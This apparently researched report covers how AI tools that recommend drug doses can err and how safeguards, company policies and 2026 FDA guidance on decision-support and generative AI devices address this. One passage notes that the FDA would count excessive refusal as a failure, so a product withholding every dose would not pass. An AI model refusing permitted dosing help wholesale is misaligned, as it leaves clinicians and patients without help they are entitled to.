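| Validated calculator | No | If the unit is labelled correctly | Yes | If the rule is built in | No | If it comes from the arithmetic |
| Drug reference with passage shown | No | Some | Few | Most | Made-up doses, but not made-up patient values | Some |
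| Required fields and units | Some | Most | No | No | Some | Few |
| Dose range check | If the dose is outside the limits | If the dose is outside the limits | If the dose is outside the limits | If the dose is outside the limits | If the dose is outside the limits | Most |
| Second model with the record | Some | Most | Most | Some | Some | Most |
| Withholding the dose | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
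| Pharmacist with the record | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Most |

A calculator and a drug reference work well together because they prevent different errors. The reference supplies the threshold and the calculator does the arithmetic. A range check then stops most of the remaining extreme results. All three could still allow 1,000 mg for the epilepsy patient because they would all use the same outdated creatinine result.

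Adding more checks therefore does little good if they all depend on one model's reading of the record. At least one should get its information separately. The simplest way is for ordinary software, rather than the model, to take the weight and latest creatinine directly from the hospital's database, with their units and dates. This works when the values are in labelled fields. If a weight appears only in a doctor's free-text note, a model or a person still has to read it.

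Even a direct connection can't correct an error in the record. If a nurse mistyped the man's weight as 132 kg, the database, the calculator and the range check will all use 132. A pharmacist who has met him might be the only safeguard left.

### What companies say and what studies measure

A company's policy can reduce the harm from wrong doses without making the doses more accurate. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to use its models for tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a business that offers consumers medical guidance from Claude to have a qualified professional review the guidance first. These rules depend on human review, which has its own weaknesses, and they do little to protect someone who asks a chatbot directly for a dose.

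Makers of clinical tools put more emphasis on their sources. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes the clinical reference UpToDate, says its UpToDate Expert AI draws only on UpToDate's content. A curated source should make invented doses and outdated thresholds less common. But the model could still read the wrong row of a dosing table or use an old laboratory result, and knowing the source doesn't tell us how often that happens.

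Independent tests are better evidence, but they cover only a few situations. For example, OpenEvidence did well on three patients with kidney failure, but that did not rule out the dangerous heart-drug dose found in Wisconsin. OpenAI's own test, HealthBench, is much larger, but most of its rubrics would not detect a wrong dose.

To help hospitals choose a tool, the company could report what share of the tool's doses agree with the current label, separately for patients with healthy and failing kidneys, and how far off the wrong doses were. It could also state whether the tool calculates doses with tested code, and whether it takes weights and laboratory results from labelled fields or relies on the model to extract them from the notes.

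### US rules on software that recommends doses

In the US, a 2016 law exempts some medical software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out how it interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as laboratory results or guidelines.
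3. It supports a health professional's decision without dictating it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that analyses the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device, because the stream counts as a signal. A single potassium or glucose result is treated as medical information instead.

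In one FDA example, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin can be exempt. In another, software that uses the patient's digoxin level to identify likely poisoning and recommend the antidote is a device because it directs treatment and the decision is urgent.

The only example that calculates a drug dose is a tool that helps people with diabetes work out how much insulin to take before a meal. It is a device because patients use it and the decision is urgent. In general, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the legal definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some lower-risk products. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because a product's status depends on its intended use, and people can ask a chatbot about anything.

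The main change for doctors' tools in 2026 is that the FDA says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions in the guidance. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, objected that it imposed conditions that arguably had no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026).

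It's less clear how this applies to a dose. The levetiracetam label gives a range of 250 to 500 mg twice a day for a clearance below 30, so more than one dose is appropriate. A tool that recommended only 500 mg might not qualify, while one that displayed the range probably would.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends several of the safeguards described above. The software should identify the information it needs, explain how to obtain it, and point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values. It should also identify its sources, with the date or version of any guideline, and keep drug information current. For interaction alerts, the FDA suggests a direct link to an up-to-date source such as DailyMed, the US government's collection of drug labels. A tool that followed this advice would show the epilepsy patient's doctor which creatinine result it had used, though the FDA doesn't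 specifically recommend showing the date of each test.

These are recommendations, and developers may meet the condition in other ways. Exempt tools don't need FDA clearance, so the agency doesn't check their doses before they go on sale. The exemption relies on doctors to review the advice. The FDA excludes urgent decisions from the exemption because people tend to trust automated suggestions too much, especially in a hurry. But radiologists and other doctors have followed wrong AI advice in experiments with no emergency. Routine prescriptions, where a plausible wrong dose is easiest to miss, may therefore get the least outside checking.

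The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. It lists the corrected version as final.

### Proposed tests for generative AI

The FDA is also considering how to evaluate devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, raises the idea of assessing these devices roughly as doctors are assessed, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

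According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one of ten proposed areas for testing is quantitative analysis, including doses based on weight and kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values. Another is whether answers stay the same when testers repeat or reword a question, which would expose tools that give different doses from one session to the next. A third treats false confidence about outdated information as a safety failure. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, and it has lobbied for some of these ideas.

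The tests would apply to the finished product, not just the underlying model. This matters for doses because the same model can perform very differently when it has a calculator or a drug reference. The FDA would also count excessive refusal as a failure, so a product that withheld every dose would not pass.

The FDA would ask for more evidence when the risk was higher. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank as low risk, and advice on adjusting a patient's long-acting insulin would rank as high risk, even if the software only provided information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the ranking. Tools for patients could rank higher than tools for doctors because patients are less able to check the answers.

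UpDoc, a product the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model without letting it choose the treatment. Innolitics describes it as a conversational model wrapped around a fixed protocol, under a clinician's supervision. MedTech Dive has since reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Both accounts can be true if UpDoc is not yet on sale, or if MedTech Dive counts only devices in which the generative model makes the medical decision.

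Hundreds of patients, healthcare providers and companies commented on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety of these devices because, they say, developers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That would shift some of the burden away from the doctor, whose review is the basis of the current exemption for decision-support software.

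The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI during its 2027 fiscal year, which ends in September 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Zhang and colleagues found no guidance from pharmacy's professional regulators on using AI tools safely, although their main literature search dates from March 2025.
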